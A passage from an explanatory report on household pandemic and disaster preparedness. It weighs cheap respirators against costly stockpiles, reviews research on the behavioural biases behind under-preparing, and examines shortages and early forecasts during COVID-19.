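Gawn complains that many people think of Civil Defence as "a standing army" that will turn up when disaster strikes, and warns that families could be alone for hours or even days. Those people are mistaken about the help available, but moral hazard can arise even when people's expectations are accurate. Moral hazard should have the least effect in those first days, because people need water before help arrives and a household's own supply keeps almost its full value. Expected help should matter more for losses that can be made good later, such as a flooded kitchen, so it should reduce spending on insurance and flood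 barriers more than spending on bottled water.

The surveys provide little evidence that moral hazard explains why households lack supplies. Expecting help is moral hazard only if it leads people to prepare less, and 89 per cent of New Zealanders think they ought to be able to manage by themselves.

### A $30 measure and a $3,000 one

These reasons are much stronger against expensive measures than against cheap ones. A reusable respirator starts at about $30. Six months of food for a couple, at $6 a day each, costs about $2,200, and an $800 generator brings the total to $3,000.

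Cost is a good reason for most people not to spend the $3,000, since the interest alone would be $900 a year on a credit card at 30 per cent. Anyone who can pay for a takeaway meal can pay $30 for a mask. The exceptions are people who would have to go without something they need, or who would leave the $30 on the card for years. There are many such people, and a free mask would help them, but lecturing them about preparedness would achieve nothing.

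Many families in flats have no room for the food, but the respirator fits in a shoebox. Help from others is a good substitute for spending the $3,000, because hunger and cold come on slowly enough for relatives, neighbours or the army to help. Nobody can undo an infection, although hospitals can treat it. People could still rely on others for the mask if they believe the state will hand masks out in time, but in the earlier calculation having one was still worth $1,400 to someone 90 per cent confident of that.

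A household could put the $3,000 towards more pressing risks, by buying a new boiler, dental work or several months' cushion against losing a job. Spending $30 would hardly reduce what it has for these. It is also more reasonable to doubt that the larger purchase is worthwhile. On the assumptions used earlier for three weeks of food, staying out of the shops for an entire pandemic would be worth at most $5,600 to a couple without masks, and at most $560 to a couple who wear respirators when they shop. For the second couple, the purchase's use in blackouts and shortages would have to justify most of the $3,000. The remaining doubt about buying a mask is whether the buyer would wear it.

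People told FEMA in 2024 that they did not know what to do, and this obstacle is proportionally larger for the cheap measure. Finding out which respirator to buy, in which size and with which filters, might take two hours. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that more than doubles the cost of a $30 mask, but it adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of the food and generator. A mask is still good value at $70, but only people who already suspect this will spend the two hours. Official advice gives them little reason to suspect it, since neither FEMA's twelve actions nor the main items on Britain's Be Ready checklist include a mask.

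## Why people put off preparing for rare disasters

Some households have good reasons for not owning a $30 mask, but most have probably never thought about it. *The Ostrich Paradox* (Meyer and Kunreuther, 2017) traces most errors in preparing for disasters to six biases: myopia, amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding. Meyer told Wharton Magazine that people are unlikely to lose their biases and should plan around them, as ostriches, unable to fly, have learned to run. The evidence for the six biases is uneven, and one of the best-known experiments has not held up.

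### Myopia and amnesia

Myopia means weighing the costs and benefits of protection over too short a period. A mask costs $30 today but, even on Kaufman's figures, removes only about 0.01 percentage points of risk in any one year, which is easy to treat as zero.

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, tested whether the period over which a risk is described affects people's choices. In their first experiment, 1,076 people recruited online began each round with $95 and chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of losing $45. About one participant in a hundred, picked using the Florida lottery, would play for real money. Half of the participants read that the gamble had a 1 per cent chance of a loss each time. The other half read that it had a 26 per cent chance of at least one loss in 30 plays, which is the same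 risk. In the first round, about 58 per cent of the first group chose the certain loss, compared with 70 per cent of the second.

People who already thought thirty rounds ahead would have made the same choices in either group. The experiments also suggest that the larger number caused most of the difference, although people responded to it less when it covered a longer period.

In a pandemic, short-sightedness can also matter over a few weeks. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Tim Harford's *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (2020) describes a 1975 experiment by William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in which people forecasting this kind of growth often guessed too low by a factor of ten. With a three-day doubling time, an error of that size puts a person about ten days behind the outbreak. A household that waits to shop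 until things look serious could easily find that others have already bought what it needs.

Amnesia is forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly. Meyer and Kunreuther's usual example is the homeowner who buys flood insurance after a flood and cancels it a few years later, having made no claim. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* (2024) followed residents of Florida and Texas for five years. The residents judged hurricane risk mostly by recent storms or ones they expected soon, and few had flood insurance or had strengthened their homes. About 47 per cent of those invited agreed to take part, and those who refused may have been even less concerned about hurricanes.

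The games give weaker support. Chaudhry and colleagues had people choose between a certain loss and a gamble fifteen times in a row, and told them after each round whether a loss had occurred. In the first experiment, the share choosing the certain loss fell by about one percentage point per round while nothing went wrong. When the game was presented as a choice about flood insurance, this drift appeared among people who lived in flood-prone areas but not in two other samples. After seeing a loss, people did not drift back to gambling. However, the fifteen rounds, each representing a year, took place in one online session, so participants had little time to forget.

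The share of Americans who reported preparing for a pandemic fell after 2021. Forgetting could explain the decline, but so could people having finished their preparations. People can forget a disaster as rare as the 1918 influenza without any bias, because by 2020 almost nobody alive could remember it.

### Optimism

Meyer considers optimism the most fundamental of the six biases. It includes underestimating a danger and, more commonly, believing that the danger will fall on somebody else.

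In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 students how their chances of various events, from a good job to an early heart attack, compared with those of their classmates. They overwhelmingly expected more of the good events and fewer of the bad ones. These answers do not by themselves prove a bias, because although not everyone can be luckier than average, most people can have a below-average risk of a rare harm. If one student in ten has a 50 per cent chance of an early heart attack and the rest have a 5 per cent chance, the average is 9.5 per cent, and nine students in ten are right to put themselves below it.

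According to Harford, Meyer's study of Hurricane Sandy found that as the storm approached in 2012, coastal residents expected more damage than professional meteorologists did, but were confident that other people would suffer it. A more accurate forecast would therefore not have worried them more.

People find similar reasons to think a pandemic will not affect them. *Community responses to communication campaigns for influenza A (H1N1)* (Gray, MacDonald and colleagues, 2012) describes eight discussion groups held in New Zealand after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, with 80 people drawn mainly from groups that the health ministry considered vulnerable. One participant said they hardly ever caught flu and seemed to have natural immunity. Another discounted the deaths in Mexico because they did not know what Mexican hospitals were like. Several thought distance would protect them, although students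 returning from a school trip had brought the virus to New Zealand. The study was too small to show how common these views were, and people who expected a mild pandemic were right.

People who wrongly expect to escape a hurricane mostly endanger their own households, but the same optimism does more harm in an epidemic because they may also infect others.

### Inertia and herding

People who are unsure what to do tend to leave things as they are, even when changing them would be easy. Gretchen Chapman, a psychologist then at Rutgers University, reported a test of this in 2010. Her team randomly divided 478 university employees into two groups and emailed them about flu vaccination. One group received appointments that they could change or cancel, and the other received a link for booking one. In the first group 45 per cent were vaccinated, compared with 33 per cent in the second.

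To get a reusable mask, a household has to decide to buy one, choose a model and check the size. It can put off each of these steps indefinitely without ever deciding against the mask.

Herding is copying what others do. Kunreuther told Wharton Magazine that some of it comes from wanting company when afraid, and some from believing that other people know more. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in the late 1960s by letting smoke into a room where people sat answering a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those sitting alone reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, about 98 per cent of groups would have done so. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten real participants reported it.

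Copying others discourages people from preparing because preparations are hard to see. People keep masks in cupboards, so a street where a third of households own one looks the same as a street where none do. But empty shelves and full trolleys are easy to see, so copying can also cause a sudden rush to buy, like the one at Costco in November 2026.

### Simplification and the threshold of concern

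People often deal with complicated risks by considering only some of the facts. With a rare disaster, they may consider only that it is unlikely and never think about how bad it would be. Kunreuther and other researchers describe a threshold of concern, a probability below which a person treats the risk as zero.

In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another, 250 in 1,000 were blue, and drawing one meant losing only 4 points. The average loss was one point for every urn, and so was the insurance premium. People bought more insurance as the losses became smaller and more likely, although someone who dislikes risk should insure against the large losses first.

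Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report the same pattern from a five-hour computer game in which players managed a farm and were paid according to their results. Their research group also interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Many did not know they could buy disaster insurance, or had little idea of the odds. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid, which is further evidence that moral hazard is not the main reason people fail to prepare. In both the game and the interviews, people said they were reluctant to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic found this understandable, since people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and could do nothing else if they attended to every small threat.

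The urn result has not replicated well. *To Insure or not to Insure*, published in 2000 by the insurance researcher Michael Theil, reviewed the attempts. In 1980 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker used money in place of points and found the opposite preference, with people more willing to insure against rare, large losses. Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville found the same in 1994 when people met the questions one at a time. When the questions came as a set, between 40 and 60 per cent of people insured against each loss, with no clear pattern.

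Theil then described losses to 118 students in Vienna as sums of money and gave the odds as losses per thousand. About 60 per cent insured against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, and only 28 per cent against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. He concluded that the unusual format of the original experiment had produced its finding. Later experiments in which people could lose money they had earned had similar results.

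Some people may still ignore risks below a certain probability, even if the average shows no such threshold. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, an experiment with large sums at stake, many people would pay nothing to insure against very unlikely losses, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and their level of worry affected their offers much more than their estimate of the odds did. The odds of a severe pandemic are also vague, so the exact probability given in a leaflet may matter less than whether the leaflet worries the reader.

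### Described risks and experienced ones

In flood-prone parts of the United States, relatively few people buy flood insurance voluntarily. Chaudhry and colleagues cite an official estimate that only 17 per cent of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had any. This is puzzling because prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choices, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. That would help to explain why people buy lottery tickets, but it should also lead them to over-prepare for rare disasters.

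In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues reported in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. They gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small sums. One choice resembled insurance: lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Among students who read those odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing. Only 28 per cent of them took the certain loss. Over six choices between gambles, the gap between the two groups averaged 36 percentage points, and the students who had pressed the buttons gave the rare event less weight every time.

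Few of the students had seen the rare event often enough. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. An event with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear in seven presses almost half the time. In one problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize that made the better gamble worth taking. Even if 1,000 people each pressed a button 20 times, about 392 of them would see the 10 per cent event once or never, although the average is twice.

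Each of the original percentages comes from only 25 students, and later experiments have found smaller gaps. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) pools many studies and reports an average gap of 18.7 points when one option is safe, as insurance is, and 7 points when both are risky. So the effect is real, but roughly half as large as it first appeared.

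The threshold explains why some people ignore small odds that they have read. But people have usually not been told the odds of a pandemic, and they ignore the risk because they learn from experience. If a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 has a 1.7 per cent chance of starting each year, there is about a 60 per cent chance that thirty years will pass without one. For a pandemic like that of 1918, the chance is about 93 per cent. A person who relies on memory can therefore conclude, without any mistake in reasoning, that such pandemics do not happen.

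Experience since 2020 no longer leads people to ignore pandemics. A 45-year-old has now seen one severe pandemic in 27 years of adult life, a rate of nearly 4 per cent a year, which is higher than most of the researchers' estimates. But that experience also suggests that the next pandemic will resemble COVID-19. In Kaufman's calculation, more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from pandemics like that of 1918, so people who judge from COVID-19 alone overlook most of the reason for owning a mask.

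### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan headed for New Orleans, and officials warned more than a million people to leave before it turned aside. The near miss exposed the city's vulnerabilities. Eleven months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed hundreds of residents.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested whether near misses make people less cautious. In one experiment people chose how much flood insurance to buy, and in another they decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. People who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance, in some cases none, and were less willing to evacuate. According to the press release on Newswise, the result held for professionals in risk analysis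 and natural disasters as well as for the public.

The effect of a near miss depends on what people notice about it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks when they see the event as a disaster that did not occur. In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found no such complacency when the near miss had done visible damage. A near miss without damage made people more optimistic in general, and that optimism explained why they took less protection, but their appetite for risk did not change.

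Evidence from real evacuations is less clear. The Crisis Response Journal cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran followed, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. Deciding about an imaginary storm has no real consequences, and people watching a real one on the news have much more information to consider than how the last storm turned out.

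SARS in 2003 was a near miss for most of the world. It killed fewer than 800 people, and interest in a vaccine faded after 2004. Meyer told Harford that people can wrongly conclude from such events that the authorities have everything under control. Health officials did contain SARS, so that conclusion was partly right, but a virus that spreads before people fall ill is much harder to stop.

South Korea fits the finding about visible damage. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015 and caused panic, partly because the government bungled its response. Many observers credit that experience for the country's fast reaction to COVID-19. But South Koreans are largely unconcerned by North Korea's weapons. Hertwig and Wulff count 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, none of which led to an attack.

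For families who lost nobody, COVID-19 may come to feel like a near miss. Some of the New Zealanders in Gray's groups reasoned this way about swine flu. They thought officials had overreacted and expected future pandemics to be similar. Gray and colleagues call this normalisation bias.

### Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias sounds similar but affects people while a disaster is happening. It is the tendency to interpret signs of danger as part of an ordinary day and so do nothing until it is too late. Harford's examples are the slow reactions of people at Pompeii in AD 79 and at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001.

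Historical examples are weak evidence of normalcy bias, because people rarely record the alarms they ignored without coming to harm. Someone in an office who assumes that a fire alarm is a drill is nearly always right. Latané and Darley's smoke experiment is better evidence, because it compared how people responded to the same sign of danger when they were alone and when they were with others. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, so normalcy bias on its own can explain the inaction of at most a quarter. Much of what looks like normalcy bias in a crowd is probably herding.

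Delay matters most for people who plan to buy supplies once a warning comes, because they need to act quickly on early news. In mid-February 2020, Harford interviewed an epidemiologist and worked out that her estimates implied 50 million deaths. He believed the estimates but did not buy even extra spaghetti.

### Ebola and public spending

People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability, so vivid events should make them worry more. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 allowed a test of this. *Catastrophic Risk* (Pike, Shogren and colleagues, 2020) compares surveys of 321 Americans in July 2013 and another 357 in early 2015, which asked almost the same questions about public policies to prevent deaths from pandemics, terrorism and environmental disasters.

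In 2013, respondents valued saving one life from terrorism as much as saving nearly 1.5 lives from a pandemic or two from an environmental disaster. These ratios had barely changed after months of alarming news about Ebola. Pike and colleagues converted them into money using the $9.4 million value that the US government then placed on preventing a traffic death. The implied value of preventing a pandemic death rose from about $4.0 million to $4.4 million.

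They conclude that Americans undervalue pandemic risk even after a scare, but their data support a narrower conclusion. People may want to prevent terrorist killings more than deaths from disease because they consider murder worse than illness, which isn't a mistake about probability. Ebola killed only two people in the United States, so many Americans could have seen it as a near miss, or as proof that their hospitals could cope. The two samples were also small and contained different people.

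The survey covered government policy, not what people kept at home. Someone could think the state spends too little on pandemics and own no mask, or keep emergency supplies and resent paying taxes for public preparedness.

### Whether six biases explain too much

Researchers can use the six biases to explain almost any behaviour, which makes them of little use for understanding why one family prepares and another doesn't. If a family has no supplies, researchers can say it was optimistic or myopic. If it stockpiled supplies before the Year 2000 bug, they can say it was copying its neighbours or found disaster easy to imagine.

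Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, recommend a "behavioral risk audit". A planner names a hazard, works out how each of the six biases would show itself and how it could lead to under-preparedness, and then looks for remedies and ranks them. The audit has no step for checking whether people have already prepared enough, or too much, so the planner will find under-preparedness wherever they apply it.

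Even experiments can produce results that fit opposite biases. In Chaudhry and colleagues' first experiment, a loss in round 4 made people about 7 points less likely to choose the safe option in the next round, while a loss in round 11 made them about 6 points more likely. The first result fits the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a loss is less likely just after one has happened, and the second fits a tendency to give too much weight to recent events. The team did not explain the difference.

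A defender of the biases can reply that many of them yield predictions in advance, and that some of those predictions have failed, which would not happen if the biases could explain everything. Theil's students did not ignore rare losses, Hurricane Bertha did not stop people from evacuating, and Ebola did not change the value that Americans put on pandemic deaths. Other predictions have held up, including that people treat risks described to them differently from risks they have experienced.

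The threshold idea also predicts over-preparing, because people worried enough to cross it may pay far more than the risk justifies. That experiment on very unlikely losses would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, in which many people do nothing and a few fill a bunker.

The objection still applies when someone uses the biases to explain one household's behaviour. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used seventeen standard models, including prospect theory, to predict what insurance each would buy. The models often did worse than random guesses. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, an experiment about hurricane cover, 63 per cent of people behaved as a rational buyer would. Biases can help explain why households lack a measure that is worth having, but whether it is worth having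 depends on its costs and benefits.

### What gets people to prepare

The table shows the results of experiments that tested ways to raise protection. The first four rows give opening-round figures from Chaudhry and colleagues' games. The fifth is from the trial described earlier, which compared classes to posted leaflets, and the last is from Chapman's experiment.

| Change | Who took part | Outcome | Without | With |
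|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss over 30 plays, not one | 1,076 people online | Chose the certain loss | 58% | 70% |
| Chance of flood over 30 years, not one | 2,076 people online | Bought insurance in a game | 62% | 77% |
| Same | 1,051 people online | Bought insurance in a game | 56% | 68% |
| Same | 1,019 residents of flood-prone areas | Bought insurance in a game | 72% | 78% |
| Classes, not leaflets | American households | Stored water | 80% | 95% |
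| Appointment already made | 478 university staff | Had a flu vaccination | 33% | 45% |

Stretching the period costs nothing, and its effect lasted through all fifteen rounds of the games. A higher premium reduced sales by about 10 points but did not weaken the effect. The effect was smallest among people who faced real floods, partly because so many of them bought insurance anyway, and in that group it disappeared in the round after a simulated flood.

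Meyer and Kunreuther suggest telling people that a 1-in-100 yearly risk is a "greater than 1-in-4 chance" over 25 years. The correct figure is 22 per cent, which Kunreuther and Slovic gave in 1977. The chance passes one in four only after 29 years.

A government that stated the risk of a pandemic over a longer period would also have to choose which probability to use. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 64 to 78 per cent chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 over fifty years. Kaufman estimates that a given person has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic over the same period. A government could honestly use either figure, but the first would probably persuade far more people to buy bunkers, and the second is the one that matters when deciding whether to buy a mask. Since people respond largely to the size of the number, the method could lead them to over-prepare as easily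 as to prepare well.

Only the last two experiments changed what people did outside a game. Classes take up an evening and reach only those willing to attend, while a default reaches everyone. A government could apply Chapman's method by posting a reusable mask to every household that did not decline one. People would then not need to find out which model to buy, though some would get the wrong size and many would never open the box.

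Meyer and Kunreuther's other remedies suit floods better than disease. They propose attaching loans for flood-proofing to the mortgage, so that savings on insurance premiums exceed the repayments from the first year. They also propose insurance policies that last several years, and a seal of approval for protected houses that neighbours can see. These measures reward careful owners through their insurance or the value of their house. Insurers don't give discounts for keeping a respirator at home, and owning one doesn't raise the value of the house.

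## COVID-19 as a test of household preparedness

During COVID-19, water and power stayed on in rich countries and supermarkets kept restocking, so a family that had prepared for three days without help, as governments advise, never needed most of its kit. Masks, tests, hospital care, income and space at home ran short instead.

### What ran short, and for how long

The dates in the table are approximate and apply to the United States, where shortages varied from town to town.

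| Good | When it was hard to buy | What owning it beforehand did |
|---|---|---|
| Tap water, mains power | Never | Nothing |
| Rice, pasta, flour, tinned food | March to May 2020 | Allowed fewer shopping trips |
| Toilet paper | March to June 2020 | Saved money and queueing |
| Hand sanitiser | March to summer 2020 | Saved money, with little effect on infection |
| Disinfectant wipes | March 2020 to early 2021 | Almost nothing |
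| Fever medicine, asthma inhalers | Some weeks in spring 2020 | Brought relief, and mattered greatly to asthmatics |
| N95 respirators | Late January 2020 to early 2021 | Reduced infection while others went without |
| Home tests | Not on sale until late 2020, then scarce that winter and the next | Nobody could have owned one |

Most of these shortages made households spend more money and time. Fortune (2020) reported that American authorities received 6,000 complaints about price gouging in the month to late March 2020, including some about $80 hand sanitiser and a 50 per cent rise in the price of rice. Refinery29 (2020) reported that sanitiser and toilet paper sold on Amazon for up to ten times their earlier price between April and mid-August. *Prime Gouging*, a report on Amazon by the consumer group Public Citizen, describes how shops such as Target and Costco limited how much each customer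 could buy. Someone who already had $20 worth of these goods might have saved $100 and several trips. The sanitiser did little for their health, because the virus spread mainly through the air.

Stored food was useful partly because it let people shop less often. *Settings for non-household transmission of SARS-CoV-2 during the second lockdown* (Hoskins, Beale and colleagues, 2022) followed 10,475 adults in England and Wales, 874 of whom caught the virus outside their homes during the second wave. People who shopped more than once a week had 1.69 times the odds of infection. The study attributed about 35 per cent of the infections caught outside the home to shopping.

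That is much more than the tenth assumed in this report's earlier calculation for three weeks of food. At 35 per cent, the food's benefit rises from $1,120 to about $3,900 for a couple without masks, and from $112 to about $390 for a couple who wear respirators in shops, which is more than the food's $225 cost over ten years. The larger share probably applies only during a lockdown, when shops are almost the only places open. Frequent shoppers may also take more risks in other ways, which would make shopping look more dangerous than it is.

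### The missing masks

By the end of February 2021, COVID-19 had killed about half a million Americans, or 0.15 per cent of the population. Roughly a third of them lived in nursing homes and similar institutions, where masks stored at home were no help. For everyone else, the risk of death was about 0.1 per cent. If wearing a respirator halved that risk, as Kaufman assumes, and each death avoided is valued at $14 million, wearing one was worth about $7,000 to the average person that year. For adults under 40, who accounted for only about 7,000 of the deaths, it was worth about $500.

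These figures overstate the value of having bought the mask early, because people could often find one later. By the summer of 2020 online shops were selling KN95s, the Chinese equivalent of N95s, though many were counterfeit. About 130,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of June. If a household could have bought good masks from July, owning them beforehand was worth about a quarter as much, or $1,800 on average and $130 to someone under 40, so a $30 mask was still a good purchase in both cases.

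The N95 shortage continued even when masks were available. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Can't find an N95 mask?* (2021) reported that the big American manufacturers were making 120 million N95s a month in February 2021, while the health sector needed 3.5 billion a year. That covered about two-fifths of the need. Yet Roll Call's *Masks stack up in US warehouses as nurses reuse N95 respirators* (2021) reported that smaller American manufacturers had 233 million N95s or equivalents in warehouses and could make 298 million a month. At full capacity, those companies alone could have met the health sector's need.

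PBS NewsHour's *Hospitals still ration medical N95 masks as stockpiles swell* (2021), based on an Associated Press investigation, blamed the federal government for failing to coordinate supply and give hospitals clear rules. DemeTech, a Florida manufacturer, had about 30 million masks in stock and sold boxes of 20 to the public for $75, but Google and Facebook did not allow it to advertise them, according to the George Herald's *US manufacturer stuck with 30 mln N95 masks* (2021). WFAE (2021) reported that 260 million American-made masks were unused by June, which their makers blamed on cheap Chinese imports. A household that counts on buying masks during a pandemic therefore depends on distributors and advertising rules as well as factories.

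### Savings, remote work and space

American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020. The government replaced much of the lost income for many laid-off workers, with cheques of $1,200 and an extra $600 a week in unemployment benefit until the end of July. Savings were most useful in the weeks before the money arrived, and to people who did not qualify for it.

Where governments could do less, income decided who could stay at home. In *Population-Level Preparedness About Preventive Practices Against Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a survey of adults in Bangladesh, 52.7 per cent agreed that their finances forced them to go to work. Many families in Nepal had too little food and money to cope and no space to isolate a sick person, according to *Household preparedness for emergencies during COVID-19 pandemic*. A month's supply of rice would have helped a Bangladeshi labourer stay at home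 for that long only if the rent could also be deferred.

In Britain, rates of infection and death differed greatly between occupations, probably in large part because only some people could work from home. Hoskins and colleagues found that people who left home for work had 1.2 times the odds of infection, and people who used public transport more than once a week had 1.82 times the odds. They attributed about 7 per cent of infections outside the home to going to work and about 12 per cent to public transport. These shares were smaller than the share for shopping, partly because many people had already stopped commuting, while nearly everyone still bought food.

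The researchers did not measure savings or stored supplies, so their results cannot show whether these protected people more than remote work did. But someone who could work from home, had groceries delivered and had a spare bedroom avoided most of these exposures without any emergency supplies. Those advantages are expensive, and a household cannot get a different occupation or another room on short notice the way it can buy a $30 mask.

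The people most exposed to the virus had often prepared least. *Differences in Household Preparedness and Adaptation for COVID-19* (Clay and Kendra, 2022), a survey of 1,020 New Yorkers, found that households with an essential worker had 65 per cent lower odds of having made several plans, such as where to isolate or who would look after the children.

### Whether prepared households coped better

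Clay and Kendra collected the answers between late May and early September 2020, using quotas so that the sample resembled the city in age, sex, race and income. About 76 per cent of respondents had two weeks of food, 72 per cent a torch, 59 per cent medicines and 45 per cent a radio. Only 37 per cent had a plan for isolating someone at home. Clay and Kendra classed a household as well supplied if it had at least four of five items, which did not include masks. They studied who prepared but did not test whether preparing helped. Because they did the survey after the first wave, households may have acquired many of these supplies in March.

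People with little social support had 1.45 times the odds of being well supplied, and those with a weak sense of community had 1.73 times the odds. This fits the idea that people stock up when they have nobody to ask for help.

Between April 2020 and March 2021, Ferreira, Cannon and colleagues surveyed 744 people on the American Gulf Coast who had been through a climate-related disaster such as a hurricane. People who said they had prepared for such disasters had 3.49 times the odds of saying they had prepared for COVID-19. From the totals, that is roughly 86 per cent, against 64 per cent of those who said they had not prepared for disasters. Both questions allowed only yes or no, so "prepared" could mean anything from buying a bottle of sanitiser to filling a shed with supplies. The sample was also unusual, since 81 per cent were women and 62 per cent had a graduate degree. Like Clay and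 Kendra, the team did not measure who fell ill.

Other researchers have studied distress, with conflicting results. In May and June 2020, psychologists asked 409 British adults how prepared they had been before the lockdown, and those who felt better prepared reported less anxiety, depression and stress. Anxious people may judge their own preparations more harshly, however, which would produce the same pattern. In New Zealand, a research company's "coping index" showed nearly the opposite. Of the fifth of people who coped worst with lockdown, 55 per cent had begun stockpiling before it, compared with 9 per cent of those who coped best, according to the Times-Age's *Stockpilers ill at ease* (2021).

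The two results are compatible if worry makes people buy. Smith and Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday Prepping During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 384 people with an average age of 24 and found that prepping was associated with anxiety and with seeing others buy, but not with being close to the virus. If worry does drive buying, New Zealand's stockpilers would already have been worried before they stockpiled, and their poor scores would not show whether the food helped them.

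*Impacts of anxiety and socioeconomic factors on mental health*, a web survey in Japan, linked distress to a lack of groceries and toilet paper, which suggests that having them spared people some worry. It also linked distress to new work-from-home arrangements, although these reduced the risk of infection. *COVID-19 slightly reduced family resilience, coping, and disaster preparedness*, a study on the Indonesian island of Lombok, found no relation between preparedness and stress. It had only 63 respondents, none of them highly stressed, so there was little stress for preparedness to explain.

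None of these surveys compared infections in households with and without supplies, so they add little to the evidence from earlier disasters, which Mitcham and Watson also describe as mixed. The best reason to think stored food and masks reduced infection is still indirect, namely that shopping was risky and respirators filter the virus.

### January to March 2020

China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January 2020. In a poll over the next three days, 37 per cent of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States, and shops in New York and other North American cities sold out of masks before the end of the month. The same pollsters had found considerable concern about Ebola and Zika, so part of the reaction was a general fear of foreign diseases.

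Two online communities interested in unlikely catastrophes were discussing the virus by then. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning well, and the Effective Altruism Forum is for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. On 26 January a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated a more than 2 per cent chance that the outbreak would kill over 50 million people within a year, and advised members to prepare.

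The replies included both underestimates and overestimates of the death toll. One commenter offered to bet up to $100, at even odds, that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000 by the end of 2020. The official count reached about 1.8 million. Another estimated that a randomly chosen person had a 1-in-67 chance of dying, which implied about 120 million deaths, and staked £50 against £500 that at least 11.6 million people would die within a year. That commenter also lost, because the true toll was well below 11.6 million.

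At the end of January, the *Rationalist prepper thread* on LessWrong proposed storing a month of food and water, along with masks, gloves and goggles. It also recommended vitamins and light therapy, which have no proven value against the virus. One reply advised anyone outside China to do nothing, because nearly all other epidemics had stayed small. A 25-year-old calculated their own risk of dying as six in a million, based on about three million infections worldwide, but billions of people caught the virus within two years.

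Professional forecasters did little better. On 20 February, a group of superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project had selected for their accurate predictions, gave a 3 per cent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had reached a record high the day before that forecast and fell by about a third in the next five weeks.

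On 25 February the CDC warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The next day Canada's health minister advised people to stockpile food and medicine. By 29 February shoppers had emptied shelves at a Costco in Oregon, and by 3 March a Costco in Ontario had run out of toilet paper and bottled water. A family that waited for official advice therefore had about four days to shop in Oregon and six in Ontario, and many shops had already sold out of masks.

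Members of LessWrong later congratulated themselves on having seen the pandemic coming. Yarrow (2025), in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, called this a myth. The forum's most prominent post urging readers to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the CDC's warning, and the number of alarmed posts rose only when shops were already running out of stock. These dates support Yarrow's case against the community as a whole, but a few individuals were much earlier, including the writer who raised the alarm on 26 January, a month before the CDC.

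Evidence on how the early preparers fared is mostly anecdotal. *How we failed*, a retrospective on the same community, points to its early use of masks, its rapid testing before seeing friends, and microCOVID, an online calculator of an activity's risk. It concludes that the American members failed to influence policy despite close links to people in public health. In Britain, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, credited the community with persuading him that the government had to change course.

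Yarrow also quotes Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, who said in April 2020 that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve". Lewis added that much of their discussion was overconfident and that reading a textbook would have corrected it. Some effective altruists sterilised their groceries, and some offices put copper tape on surfaces to kill the virus. Many members were young and could work from home, so even if they caught COVID-19 less often than average, buying masks in January may have had little to do with it.

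### Acting on a modest probability

In April 2020 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in the Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* that the pandemic had been too hard to predict for anyone to deserve much blame for missing it. He wrote that officials, journalists and ordinary people had made the mistake of waiting for proof before acting, and had treated "this probably won't happen" as a reason to do nothing.

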